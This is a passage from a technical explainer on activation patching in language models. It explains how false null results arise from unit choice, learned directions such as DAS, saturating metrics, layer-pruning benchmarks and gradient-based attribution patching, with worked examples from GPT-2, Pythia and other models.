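Wu and colleagues interpret another null result in the same study too literally. The score was about zero at the tokens before the last one, which they take to suggest that those tokens rarely carry the position of the repeated name. But in the IOI circuit, the induction heads pass on this position at the second "John". The search was limited to a single direction and scored by changed answers, so it could easily have missed this information.

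### Units that are too large

Patching a large unit can hide effects with opposite signs inside it. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains both a name mover, L10H0, and a negative name mover, L10H7. If the first added 1.2 logits and the second removed 1.1, patching the attention output of the whole layer would show an effect of 0.1.

Cancellation can also happen inside one head. Consider a simplified name mover that splits its attention between the two names, with 0.8 on the right one and 0.2 on the other, and adds 2 logits per unit of attention to whichever name it copies. Its contribution to the logit difference is

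$$2 \times 0.8 - 2 \times 0.2 = 1.2$$

The clean prompt is "John and Mary … John", and the corrupted prompt is "Mary and John … John". The head copies "Mary" in both, so patching its output has no effect. But in the corrupted prompt, the head's query directs attention to the first name instead of the second, and its values at the two positions are swapped.

- If the experimenter patches only the query, the head attends mostly to the first name, which in the clean prompt is "John". Its contribution becomes −1.2, an effect of 2.4 logits.
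- If the experimenter patches only the values, the head still attends mostly to the second name, but finds "John" there. The effect is again 2.4 logits.
- If the experimenter patches both, the changes cancel and the effect is zero.

The null result for the head's output is accurate, since that output is the same on both prompts, but it doesn't show that the head fails to respond to the order of the names. The 123.6% drop that Makelov and colleagues measured after layer 8 is consistent with this, because their patch changed the signal that feeds the name movers' queries and left the names where they were.

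Separate patches for queries, keys and values would have shown this directly. Haklay and colleagues build the distinction into their circuits, where each head has a query connection at its own position and separate key and value connections for every position it can attend to.

### Directions shared by many neurons

Networks often represent a property as a direction in activation space that involves many neurons. If a direction with equal weight on 100 neurons contributes 3 logits, each neuron contributes 0.03. This resembles the case of the 50 small neurons, except that each of the 100 neurons also takes part in other directions. Patching all 100 together also replaces the activations along those directions, and the resulting effects may hide the one of interest.

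It is possible to patch the direction alone. Let $a$ be the activation in the run under test, $a'$ the activation from the other prompt, and $v$ a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

$$a + \big(v \cdot a' - v \cdot a\big)\, v$$

Patching only along a direction $v$ gives the activation the other prompt's value along $v$ and leaves its orthogonal components unchanged. Wu and colleagues argue that patching neurons one at a time is based on the assumption that each neuron has its own causal role, so it will miss functions that neurons share.

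To find the direction, experimenters often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They can then patch one feature at a time. The features aren't selected for large patching effects, because training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features.

Patching dictionary features can still produce false nulls. The dictionary may split one function over several features, each with a small effect. Its reconstruction of the activation also leaves an error, and no feature captures the information the model uses from that error. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that the effects of dictionary features need not sum to the effect of the whole activation, so the experimenter should still patch the whole activation for comparison.

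*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead splits the activation space into groups of directions that depend on each other as little as possible. Its search also doesn't use patching effects, and the paper gives this as one reason to trust its patching results.

### Effects that only a learned direction shows

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Wu and colleagues used, adjusts a direction step by step until patching it changes the output in the desired way. If patching a whole layer gives a null result, using DAS to find a direction inside that layer with a large effect is not enough to show that the null was false.

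Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals $x$. The first value changes with the input, but it is multiplied by 0 and so never affects the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

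Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two values equally, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, which matches the output for an input of 5, even though the third value hasn't changed. This happens because the first value, which the output ignores, differs between the two inputs, and patching along this direction transfers part of that difference to the second value, which is normally zero.

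They looked for the same pattern in a real model, using the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small. It sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it in IOI. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed when it swapped the position of the repeated name.

| What is patched at the last token | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
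|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction that DAS found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that cannot reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, while patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the margin. Most of this effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. That part can't affect anything by itself, so it contributed only by picking up a difference between the prompts, which the patch then transferred to the part that can. They call this an interpretability illusion.

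### The dispute over the illusion

Wu and colleagues reject the name, and argue most strongly from the small network, where everyone agrees that the third value is the correct direction. This direction also overlaps with combinations that the output weights ignore, because a change in the third value cancels a change half as large and of opposite sign in the second. Removing that part, as Makelov and colleagues did for the MLP, reduces the result of patching from 5 into 1 from 5 to 1.8. The correct direction would therefore fail the test too.

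They also argue that changing 4.2% of the answers, in a model that gets over 90% of them right, is effectively a null result. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a component that removes half of the margin matters even if it changes few answers by itself, because three such components together would reliably change the answer.

A deeper disagreement is whether it's wrong to describe the MLP as carrying the signal. One can also say that the layer contains two directions that both carry the position of the name and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues grant that this is mathematically possible but find it implausible, because it would apply to nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as real structure in the network worth knowing about.

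A researcher with a null result doesn't have to settle all of this. The stripping test isn't decisive, as the example of the third value shows. But replacing the whole MLP did not remove the signal on these prompts. A learned direction can't change that measurement, and it shows only that a different intervention at the same place would have had an effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz show how common the problem is. They start from a simple approximation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations, and let $w$ be the gradient, which says how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. Then

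$$\text{whole effect} \approx w \cdot \Delta, \qquad \text{effect of direction } d \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Suppose there are two coordinates, with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$. The prompts differ only in the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second, so patching both coordinates has an effect of 0. Patching only along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ has an effect of ½, and patching only along the other diagonal has an effect of −½, so the two cancel. In general, a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, and a search for large effects will favour such parts.

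They then compared DAS with whole-activation patching in six models at 18,221 combinations of layer and text region. The direction DAS learned had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, the direction had an effect but whole-activation patching had no significant positive effect, even when they also patched a second region of the same layer. The median of these 4,300 effects was 4% of the effect of swapping the whole prompt, but one in ten was above 43%.

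When DAS was instead trained to match the effect of the whole activation, the learned effects were close to it. This is good evidence that the excess comes mainly from the training target. Much of the excess also depends on attention. Holding the attention weights fixed removed 75% of the combined effect at the 4,300 places, which suggests that the learned direction often works by making later heads attend to a token they would otherwise give little weight.

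A direction can be right even when patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole component. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, and checked by other means that it closely follows the model's own computation. Patching this direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. They recommend patching directions in the residual stream because all communication between layers passes through it, which makes illusions less likely.

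Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting the effect of patching the whole activation beside every learned effect. If patching the whole activation has no effect, they advise against treating the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. Their comparison covers at most two regions at a time, so it could miss a function that needs three. As the simplified name mover shows, patching a whole unit can also have no effect even when there are real changes inside it. Queries and values are a safer way to look for these changes than a learned direction, because they are defined by the architecture rather than chosen for the size of their effect.

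### Coarse, then fine, then regrouped

Some of these errors come from units that are too small and others from units that are too large, so no single unit size is safe. It makes sense to start with large units because they require fewer runs. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and patching each one separately at each of 15 tokens would take more than half a million runs per prompt pair. The sweep over the residual stream takes 180, and it shows which tokens and layers are worth examining more closely.

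The next step is to patch the heads and MLP layers at those places, one token at a time, and to patch the queries, keys and values of any head of interest separately. A layer's heads are still worth patching after a null result for the whole layer if the sweep shows information arriving or leaving there.

Finally, the experimenter should rank the units that fell below the threshold, patch the highest-ranked ones as a group, and test the group on prompts not used for the ranking. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the units may be working together, or they may be redundant, which requires separate tests. If the group has no effect either, the null result applies to the group as well as its members, but only at the tokens and layers where the experimenter patched them.

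## Checking that the metric can register the change

A patch can change the right activation in the right place and shift the model's logits, yet still have a reported effect of zero. This happens when the metric is already close to its limit or doesn't depend on the logits that moved.

Most patching studies use one of five scores, all computed from the same logits:

- the logit difference between the right token and one chosen wrong token
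- the probability of the right token
- the logarithm of that probability
- accuracy, meaning whether the right token ranks first, or else its exact rank
- the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of all tokens have moved from those in a reference run

### The same change on five scales

Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible next tokens. The probability of "Mary" then depends only on the logit difference $Y$:

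$$P(\text{Mary}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-Y}}$$

If a patch cuts the logit difference from 10 to 7, the component was contributing 3 logits, which is nearly as much as GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI sentences. But the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9991. The table compares this with the same 3-logit cut from two lower starting points. The KL divergence is between the outputs before and after the patch, calculated with natural logarithms.

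| Logit difference | Probability | Fall in log probability | Top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 7 | 0.99995 → 0.9991 | 0.0009 | Unchanged | 0.0007 |
| 1.5 → −1.5 | 0.82 → 0.18 | 1.5 | Changes | 0.95 |
| −7 → −10 | 0.0009 → 0.00005 | 3.0 | Unchanged | 0.002 |

The patch would look decisive in the middle row and negligible in the top one on every score except the logit difference.

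The log probability has a ceiling but no floor, which follows from its formula:

$$\log P(\text{Mary}) = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \log \sum_t e^{\text{logit}(t)}$$

When the logit for "Mary" is much higher than the others, its own term makes up nearly all of the sum. Changing that logit then changes both parts of the formula by almost the same amount, so they cancel and the log probability barely changes. When the logit for "Mary" is far below the highest ones, the other tokens determine the sum, and the log probability changes almost one for one with the logit.

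KL divergence has a further weakness in noising experiments, where the clean run is the reference. It is zero when nothing changes and grows roughly with the square of a small change. Starting from even odds, a shift of 1 logit gives a divergence of 0.12, but a shift of 0.1 gives only 0.00125. Ten heads that each contribute 0.1 would therefore score 0.0125 in total when patched separately, and about ten times that when patched together. (Denoising is less affected, because there the experimenter compares two distances from the clean run and neither starts at zero.)

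The ceiling is less of a problem in some tasks because real vocabularies contain far more than two tokens. In IOI sentences, GPT-2 small gives the right name a much higher probability than the wrong one, but that probability is only 0.48 because most of the rest goes to other words. It can therefore still rise or fall substantially.

Different metrics can register different changes in the same patching experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for one experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the factual prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, as the answer moves into second and then first place, but shows none of the other changes. Around layer 17, the logit difference rises modestly while the probability jumps. The log probability levels off after layer 17 and the probability after layer 18, so neither can show much of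 what the last layers add.

Some researchers trust the logit difference most because, apart from a final rescaling step, it is a linear function of the residual stream, so the components' contributions to it add up. For example, a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 raises the difference between the correct name's logit and the repeated name's by 1, whatever the other components do. Its effect on the correct name's probability, however, depends on how confident the model already was.

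The choice of score can also change which part of a prompt looks important. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL on factual questions and calculated the ratio of the total effect at the subject's last token to the total effect at its middle tokens. When they replaced the subject with another one, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability but the middle tokens did by logit difference. A researcher who used only probability could easily dismiss the middle tokens.

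### Thresholds

Accuracy changes only when the right token gains or loses first place. Suppose the right token leads by 3.5 logits and three heads each contribute 1.5 to that lead. Noising any one head leaves a lead of 2.0 and the same answer, so all three heads get a score of zero. If the experimenter instead noises the heads cumulatively, the lead falls to 2.0, then 0.5, then −1.0, and whichever head is noised third gets all the credit.

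Averaging over many sentences reduces this problem, since some sentences have margins small enough for one head to reverse. But a head can have a large effect on the typical margin and still change very few answers, as L8H6 did in a search that counted only changed answers. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous scores for finding components, but consider accuracy reasonable for confirming a whole circuit, where the question is whether the model still gets the task right.

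### The floor under a probability

Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can miss a component that lowers the score of the right answer, such as the negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10. In one experiment, they changed the second "John" in the prompt to "Mary", restored one head at a time to its value on the original prompt, and measured the probability of "Mary", the right answer to the original prompt.

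The corrupted run gives "Mary" a mean probability of 0.03. Since a probability can't be negative, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. The average head had an effect of 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015. On the negative side, their two-standard-deviation rule for detecting a head puts the cutoff at

$$0.003 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.027$$

The test detects a head only if it removes at least nine-tenths of the remaining probability. L11H10 removed nearly three-quarters (a score of −0.022), so the test missed it. The logit difference and the KL divergence both detected it in the same experiment.

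With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the starting probability is 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither of the negative heads, though the logit difference still did. With Gaussian noise on the second "John", the starting probability is 0.13, and the probability metric detected both. Denoising needs a strong corruption so that there is something to restore, but a strong corruption can also make the starting probability too low to fall measurably.

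The floor also compresses positive effects. Adding 2 to the logit of "Mary" multiplies its odds by 7.4. That raises a probability of 0.27 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.0005 only to 0.0037. An experimenter who rounds to two decimal places would report the second effect as zero.

### What the logit difference leaves out

The logit difference has no ceiling or floor of this kind, but it measures only the gap between the logits of the two chosen tokens. A component that raises both names' logits equally therefore has a measured effect of zero.

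Suppose the logits are 4 for "Mary", 0.5 for "John" and 2 for "the", and a component contributes 4 to each name. Removing its contribution leaves logits of 0, −3.5 and 2. The logit difference between the two names is 3.5 before and after, but the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.86 to 0.12 and "the" becomes the model's top choice.

Zhang and Nanda count this as an advantage. A head that promotes every name may be important, but they wouldn't include it in a circuit for choosing between two names, and the logit difference excludes it. The metric is a sensible choice for studying IOI, as long as nobody takes the zero to mean that the head has no part in producing "Mary". A null result on this metric applies only to the choice between the names and leaves open how the model came to predict a name at all.

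The logit difference can also rise because the patch has damaged the model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so any disruption that makes the output more uniform lowers the wrong answer's score and looks like a recovery. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3.5, and the patch inserts a vector that carries no useful signal but disrupts later layers enough to halve every logit. The difference rises to −1.75, an apparent improvement of 1.75 logits.

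This mostly causes false positives, but it can also cause a false null. If the same vector also carried a real signal against "Mary" worth 1.75 logits, the damage and the signal would cancel. Recording the log probability of the right name helps to separate them, because general damage tends to lower it while a real recovery raises it. Recording each name's logit separately also helps, but raw logits have an arbitrary baseline (adding 1 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities), so the experimenter should first subtract the average over the vocabulary.

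### Scoring a point inside the model

Although L3H0 had no denoising effect, its signal may still have reached the later heads that normally use it. An experimenter could check by measuring something inside the model, such as the output of an S-inhibition head. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using a name mover's attention to the right name, the activation of a key neuron or dictionary feature, or the output of a small classifier trained on the activations.

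This can reveal components that every output score misses. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why with an example that philosophers of causation credit to Ned Hall. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have been in no danger.

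A threshold in a network can also hide a component's effect. Suppose the answer is right whenever feature B is above 3. B is normally 6, and noising an earlier head A lowers it to 4. Noising A doesn't change the answer, because B is still above 3. The answer still depends on B, since setting B to zero would change it, and B depends on A.

Mueller also gives conditions, due to Joseph Halpern, under which the output is certain to depend on A if B depends on A and the output depends on B. The conditions are that each possible value of B results from some value of A, and that every path from A to the output passes through B. Mueller thinks small units will rarely meet these conditions, because many neurons influence B and many paths go around it. Every path does pass through the full residual stream at the end of a layer, but that unit is too large to explain much.

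Mueller's case study uses Pythia-70M, a small language model, on numbered lists. After "1", "2" and "3", the model should continue with "4". An earlier study had mapped the dictionary features responsible, using the logit difference as the target. Its map included a succession feature in layer 3, which promotes the next item in a sequence, but no upstream features to explain how the model computed it. Mueller used the same method but made the succession feature's activation the target. The new map included upstream features missing from the first. Features for particular numbers in layer 0 led to features for lists of numbers in layer 1, and then to features for increasing sequences in layer 2. A second chain led from features for any comma to features for commas within lists of numbers.

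This is a single case, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. The new map also included a feature for numbers in citations, which may reflect the texts he used more than how the model counts. He concedes that including every local dependence would make a map unreadable. He thinks the components that affect the output may be enough for editing or shrinking a model, but predicting how it will behave on new inputs requires at least some of the others.

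Internal scores can also miss a change because they are bounded. An attention weight can't exceed 1, and a dictionary feature already at zero can't fall lower. An effect on an internal score shows that the component contributes to an intermediate step, even if patching it has no effect on the logit difference. The null result at the output may therefore be correct, but it doesn't show that the component is not part of the computation.

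### Layers that look removable

Researchers often delete whole layers to make a model smaller and faster, then check that its accuracy holds up. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal here too. The usual benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the testing software computes the probability the model gives each listed answer and picks the most likely one. The model therefore never has to write anything, and damage doesn't affect the score until a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.

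Deleting a layer can seem harmless on one benchmark and harmful on another. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that deleting layer 5 of GPT-2 Medium caused no loss on two multiple-choice benchmarks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. On LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage, it lost 9% of its accuracy after the same deletion.

The differences are much larger when more layers are removed. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, choosing the layers that changed the residual stream least, and then trained the shortened models to recover. The table shows how much of the original score two of these models kept. The Llama model was trained on answers that the full model had written, and the Gemma model on an ordinary instruction dataset.

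| Benchmark | Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Choose between two words | 103% | 96% |
| MMLU | Choose one of four answers | 98% | 87% |
| XSum | Write a short summary | 75% | 81% |
| GSM8K | Solve a school maths problem in steps | 76% | 4% |
| HumanEval+ | Complete a short program | 63% | 15% |
| MBPP+ | Write a program from a description | 39% | 10% |

On MMLU, one could conclude that Gemma barely uses the missing layers. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from about 60% to 2.5%.

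The percentages overstate how much performance the models retain on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing scores about 25% when there are four options. One shortened Llama model scored 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing, yet that was still 36% of its original score. Subtracting the guessing rate from both scores before dividing lowers Gemma's 87% on MMLU to about 78%. This reduces the contrast with GSM8K but comes far from eliminating it.

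One explanation for the rest is that writing an answer gives small errors more chances to matter. A damaged model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time will usually pick the right option, but it has only a 37% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without an error. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, saw something like this in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Its MMLU score declined gradually as they removed layers. On AIME 2024, which has hard competition problems that take long chains of reasoning, it averaged 45% with one layer removed and 15% with two. With one method of choosing layers, the share of outputs that got stuck, repeating the same long phrase at least ten times, rose from 0.1 to 0.4 with one layer removed and to 1.0 with two.

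Length can't be the whole explanation. Shrestha and colleagues also asked the models questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama reduced both the accuracy and the log probability of the right digit, even though the model had nothing else to write. For most layers, removing just that one did little harm to summarization. Some of the removed layers seem to have done arithmetic, which MMLU hardly tests. Further training didn't fully replace them. Training a shortened Llama directly on GSM8K problems raised its accuracy from 0.9% to at most 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the full model.

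*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference between tasks. Zeroing one critical layer cut accuracy on maths problems by 60–80%. For recalling facts, no single layer seemed critical apart from a few at the ends of the network, and the largest drops were 10–30%.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on the same MMLU questions in different ways (*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*). When they compared the likelihoods of the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. They attribute these drops to the role of those layers in multi-step reasoning and coherence over long texts.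 Formatting may also explain part of the drops, if a damaged model produces the right answer but not in a form the scoring software accepts. Under either explanation, removing the layers had an effect that the likelihood comparison did not register.

Deleting layers is a much cruder intervention than patching one component, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But the inference has the same problem in both cases. A claim such as "layer 20 can be removed without loss" should name the benchmark on which it was tested.

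### Testing the score before trusting the zero

Calculating an extra score takes almost no compute once the model has run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend keeping one table with a row for every patch and a column for every score. When the columns show different results, the pattern of differences often indicates why.

| What moves | What stays still | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Probability, accuracy | The run is near a ceiling or floor, or the margin is too large for one component to flip |
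| Probability, log probability | Logit difference | The component raises or lowers both candidates together |
| KL divergence | All scores based on the right answer | The change is among other tokens |
| An internal score | All output scores | The signal arrives, but later steps ignore it or cancel it |

A null result is more persuasive when several scores agree on it, but they could all be insensitive at once. To check this, the experimenter tests them on a change of known size. She subtracts 0.5 from the right token's logit after the last layer of the unpatched run, then recomputes every score. In the two-token example, this lowers the probability by 0.017 if the logit difference starts at 3.56, but by only 0.00003 if it starts at 10. When the difference starts at 10, a probability that doesn't move is therefore no evidence against an effect of half a logit. Adding 0.5 to both names' logits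 tests the opposite weakness and should leave the logit difference unchanged.

An internal score or a benchmark needs a different test, because editing the final logits may not affect it. The experimenter can instead patch a component with a known effect and check that the score changes. In IOI, noising L8H6 with three unrelated names should cause a drop of about 1.2 logits. If a score doesn't change when L8H6 is patched, its zeros for other heads are very weak evidence that those heads are unused.

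## Checking whether the zero came from a gradient approximation

Many published patching effects are estimated from gradients, and the estimate can be close to zero when the true effect is large. Researchers usually rely on these estimates when they search all the components of a large model, because exact patching needs a separate run for each one. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

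The method is called attribution patching. As Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching*, the experimenter runs the model forward once on each of the two prompts and saves the activations, then runs one backward pass to get the gradient of the score with respect to each activation. These three passes give an estimate for every component. A backward pass takes about twice the work of a forward pass, so the total work is equivalent to about four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head separately at each of 100 tokens would take 120,000 forward passes, or about 30,000 times as much computation.

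### The formula and what it assumes

For noising, the estimate is

$$\text{noising effect} \approx \big(M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

The denoising estimate uses the same difference but takes the gradient from the corrupted run. (Some papers subtract in the other order or score a loss, which reverses the sign.)

The gradient is the slope of the score at the component's starting value. If the two activations differ by 2 units and the slope is 0.3 logits per unit, the estimate is 0.6 logits. The formula assumes that the slope stays at 0.3 from the clean value to the corrupted one. The calculation doesn't test this assumption because it never runs the patched model.

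The gradient approximation also requires a metric with a useful slope. Accuracy has zero gradient with respect to practically every component, and a probability near 1 has a very small gradient, even when an exact patch would bring that probability well below 1.

Nanda recommends using the gradient approximation to generate hypotheses, then running exact patches on the components that score highest. The exact patches expose overestimates. But a component with an estimate near zero usually isn't checked this way, so Nanda considers false negatives much more serious than false positives.

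### Saturated attention

A head turns the match scores between its query and the keys into attention weights with a function called softmax. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, the weight on that key follows a sigmoid curve. If $s$ is the key's score relative to the others,

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Suppose the clean score is 8. The weight is then 0.9997, and the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.00034. The corrupted key has a score of −2, which gives a weight of 0.12. Patching it in changes the weight by −0.88, but the linear estimate of the change is −10 × 0.00034, or about −0.003. If each unit of attention adds 3 logits to the right answer, the exact noising effect is 2.6 logits and the estimate is 0.01.

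Estimating the denoising effect would catch this error. At a score of −2 the slope is 0.105, so the estimated change is 1.05, reasonably close to the true 0.88. But if the corrupted score were −8, the curve would be flat at both ends and both estimates would be near zero. Denoising isn't safer in general. Kramár and colleagues found that their improved method did notably worse on IOI prompts with denoising than with noising, and they couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

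The correction for saturation calculates the softmax exactly. For a query, it combines the corrupted query with the clean keys, computes the new attention weights, and multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. In the example, the estimated effect is 0.88 × 3, or about 2.6 logits. Only the rest of the network is still approximated linearly. Correcting all the queries and keys this way takes less compute than two forward passes.

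### Paths that nearly cancel

A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later components. Suppose its direct effect is 2.0 logits and its indirect effect is −1.8, so an exact patch has an effect of 0.2. If the gradient approximation overstates the indirect effect by 11%, giving −2.0, the estimated total effect is zero. Later components can cancel a direct effect completely, but here they cancel only most of it, and the estimate is zero because of the approximation error.

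Kramár and colleagues deal with this cancellation using GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer with that layer's gradient set to zero. Each pass leaves out the paths through one layer, so the offsetting effects don't cancel in every pass. They then add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one.

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through layer 9. The estimate is 2.0 with layer 9 removed and still zero with any other layer removed, so the combined estimate is 2.0 / 11, or about 0.18. It is close to the true value of 0.2 only by coincidence, but it is large enough for the component to get an exact patch.

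### What the two fixes recovered

AtP\* combines both fixes. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using the log probability of the next token as the score. Their prompts included the pair about Barcelona and Beijing, an IOI pair about Michael and Jessica, and a pair of unrelated text snippets. They also used 120 IOI pairs and 100 pairs in which the model has to choose between "a" and "an".

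For the Barcelona pair in the largest model, the plain estimate ranked many queries and keys far below their rank by exact effect. Patching many of these changed the attention weights a great deal, as the saturation explanation predicts. Recomputing the softmax fixed most of the errors. GradDrop improved the attention estimates less, but it substantially improved the estimates for the MLP neurons that the plain method had missed most badly.

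To check whether cancellation had caused those misses, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. Among neurons with a direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. For two of the worst misses it was 5.35 and 12.2, so their indirect effects must have been nearly as large as their direct effects and opposite in sign. The third had no direct effect, so its ratio was 0 and any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. Three neurons on one prompt pair are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

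Cancellation also tends to depend on the prompts, so GradDrop helps less when the experimenter averages over many prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for single pairs. For averages over many pairs, they recommend the softmax correction for attention and the plain estimate for neurons.

### Patching the whole residual stream

Nanda reports that the estimate is decent for small activations, such as a head's output, and bad for large ones, such as the residual stream. One reason may be layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before it enters a component.

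Kramár and colleagues analyze a toy model that only rescales a vector to length 1. Suppose the score is the first coordinate of the rescaled vector:

$$Y = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}}$$

The clean vector is $(1, 0)$ and the corrupted one is $(0, 1)$. Patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the exact noising effect is 1. But the gradient at $(1, 0)$ is zero in both coordinates, so the estimated effect is zero. A small increase in $x$ only lengthens the vector, which the rescaling undoes, and a small change in $y$ barely changes the score.

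Treating the length in the denominator as a constant makes the estimate exact here. In the toy model, this change usually helps when the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart but often hurts when they are closer. Kramár and colleagues did not test it on a language model. The exact sweep over the residual stream of GPT-2 small takes only 180 runs, so there is little reason to use an estimate there.

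### Curvature in the rest of the network

The softmax correction deals with the function immediately after a query or key. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, find that for head outputs and neurons, most of the error comes from the rest of the network. In three models, the curvature of the score (how fast its slope changes) differed from the curvature of the component's activation function by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

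Zhang and Wang conclude that earlier fixes, including AtP\*, are incomplete because they use only local information. Their argument is less persuasive for queries and keys, where the softmax comes next and can cause nearly all of the error, as in the sigmoid example. Zhang and Wang did not test queries and keys, and they left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works on different units.

Their own correction adds the next term of the Taylor series. With $D = M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted})$, gradient $g$, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, both taken at the clean value,

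$$\text{noising effect} \approx g \cdot D - \tfrac{1}{2} D^{\top} H D$$

For large changes, they divide the path from one activation to the other into several steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each step. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Gradient estimate | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps |
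|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works well for IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama, but most of the error remains on factual questions. For Pythia-410M, the activations differ so much between the prompts that a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error.

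A single correction can also fail when the function is saturated. In the sigmoid example, the curve at a score of 8 is flat and nearly straight, so adding the curvature term only changes the estimate from −0.003 to −0.02, while the true change is −0.88. Using five steps gives −0.95, because the later steps start on the steep part of the curve.

The previous token head L4H11 in GPT-2 small is one of the heads that the plain gradient underestimated. It ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by the gradient estimate, which is 4.4 times too small. An experimenter who kept only the top 26 heads by that estimate would have dropped it. The curvature correction moved it up to 12th.

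Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, which divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the gradient estimate. Values above 0.3 are a warning. In Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The score is hard to use for null results because it is undefined when the estimate is exactly zero and can be huge when the estimate is tiny, even if the error is too small to matter. The size of the curvature term in logits is more informative for these results.

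Calculating that term takes an extra backward pass for each component, while an exact patch takes one forward pass. For a short list of suspicious zeros, exact patching therefore takes less compute and is more accurate.

### The same method on two robot models

Good agreement between the two methods in one model doesn't guarantee it in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared them on models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. They changed the instruction, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched the attention output of layers in the part of the model that generates movements. They used the error of the predicted movement as the score.

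| Model | Correlation of the effects | Correlation of their ranks |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

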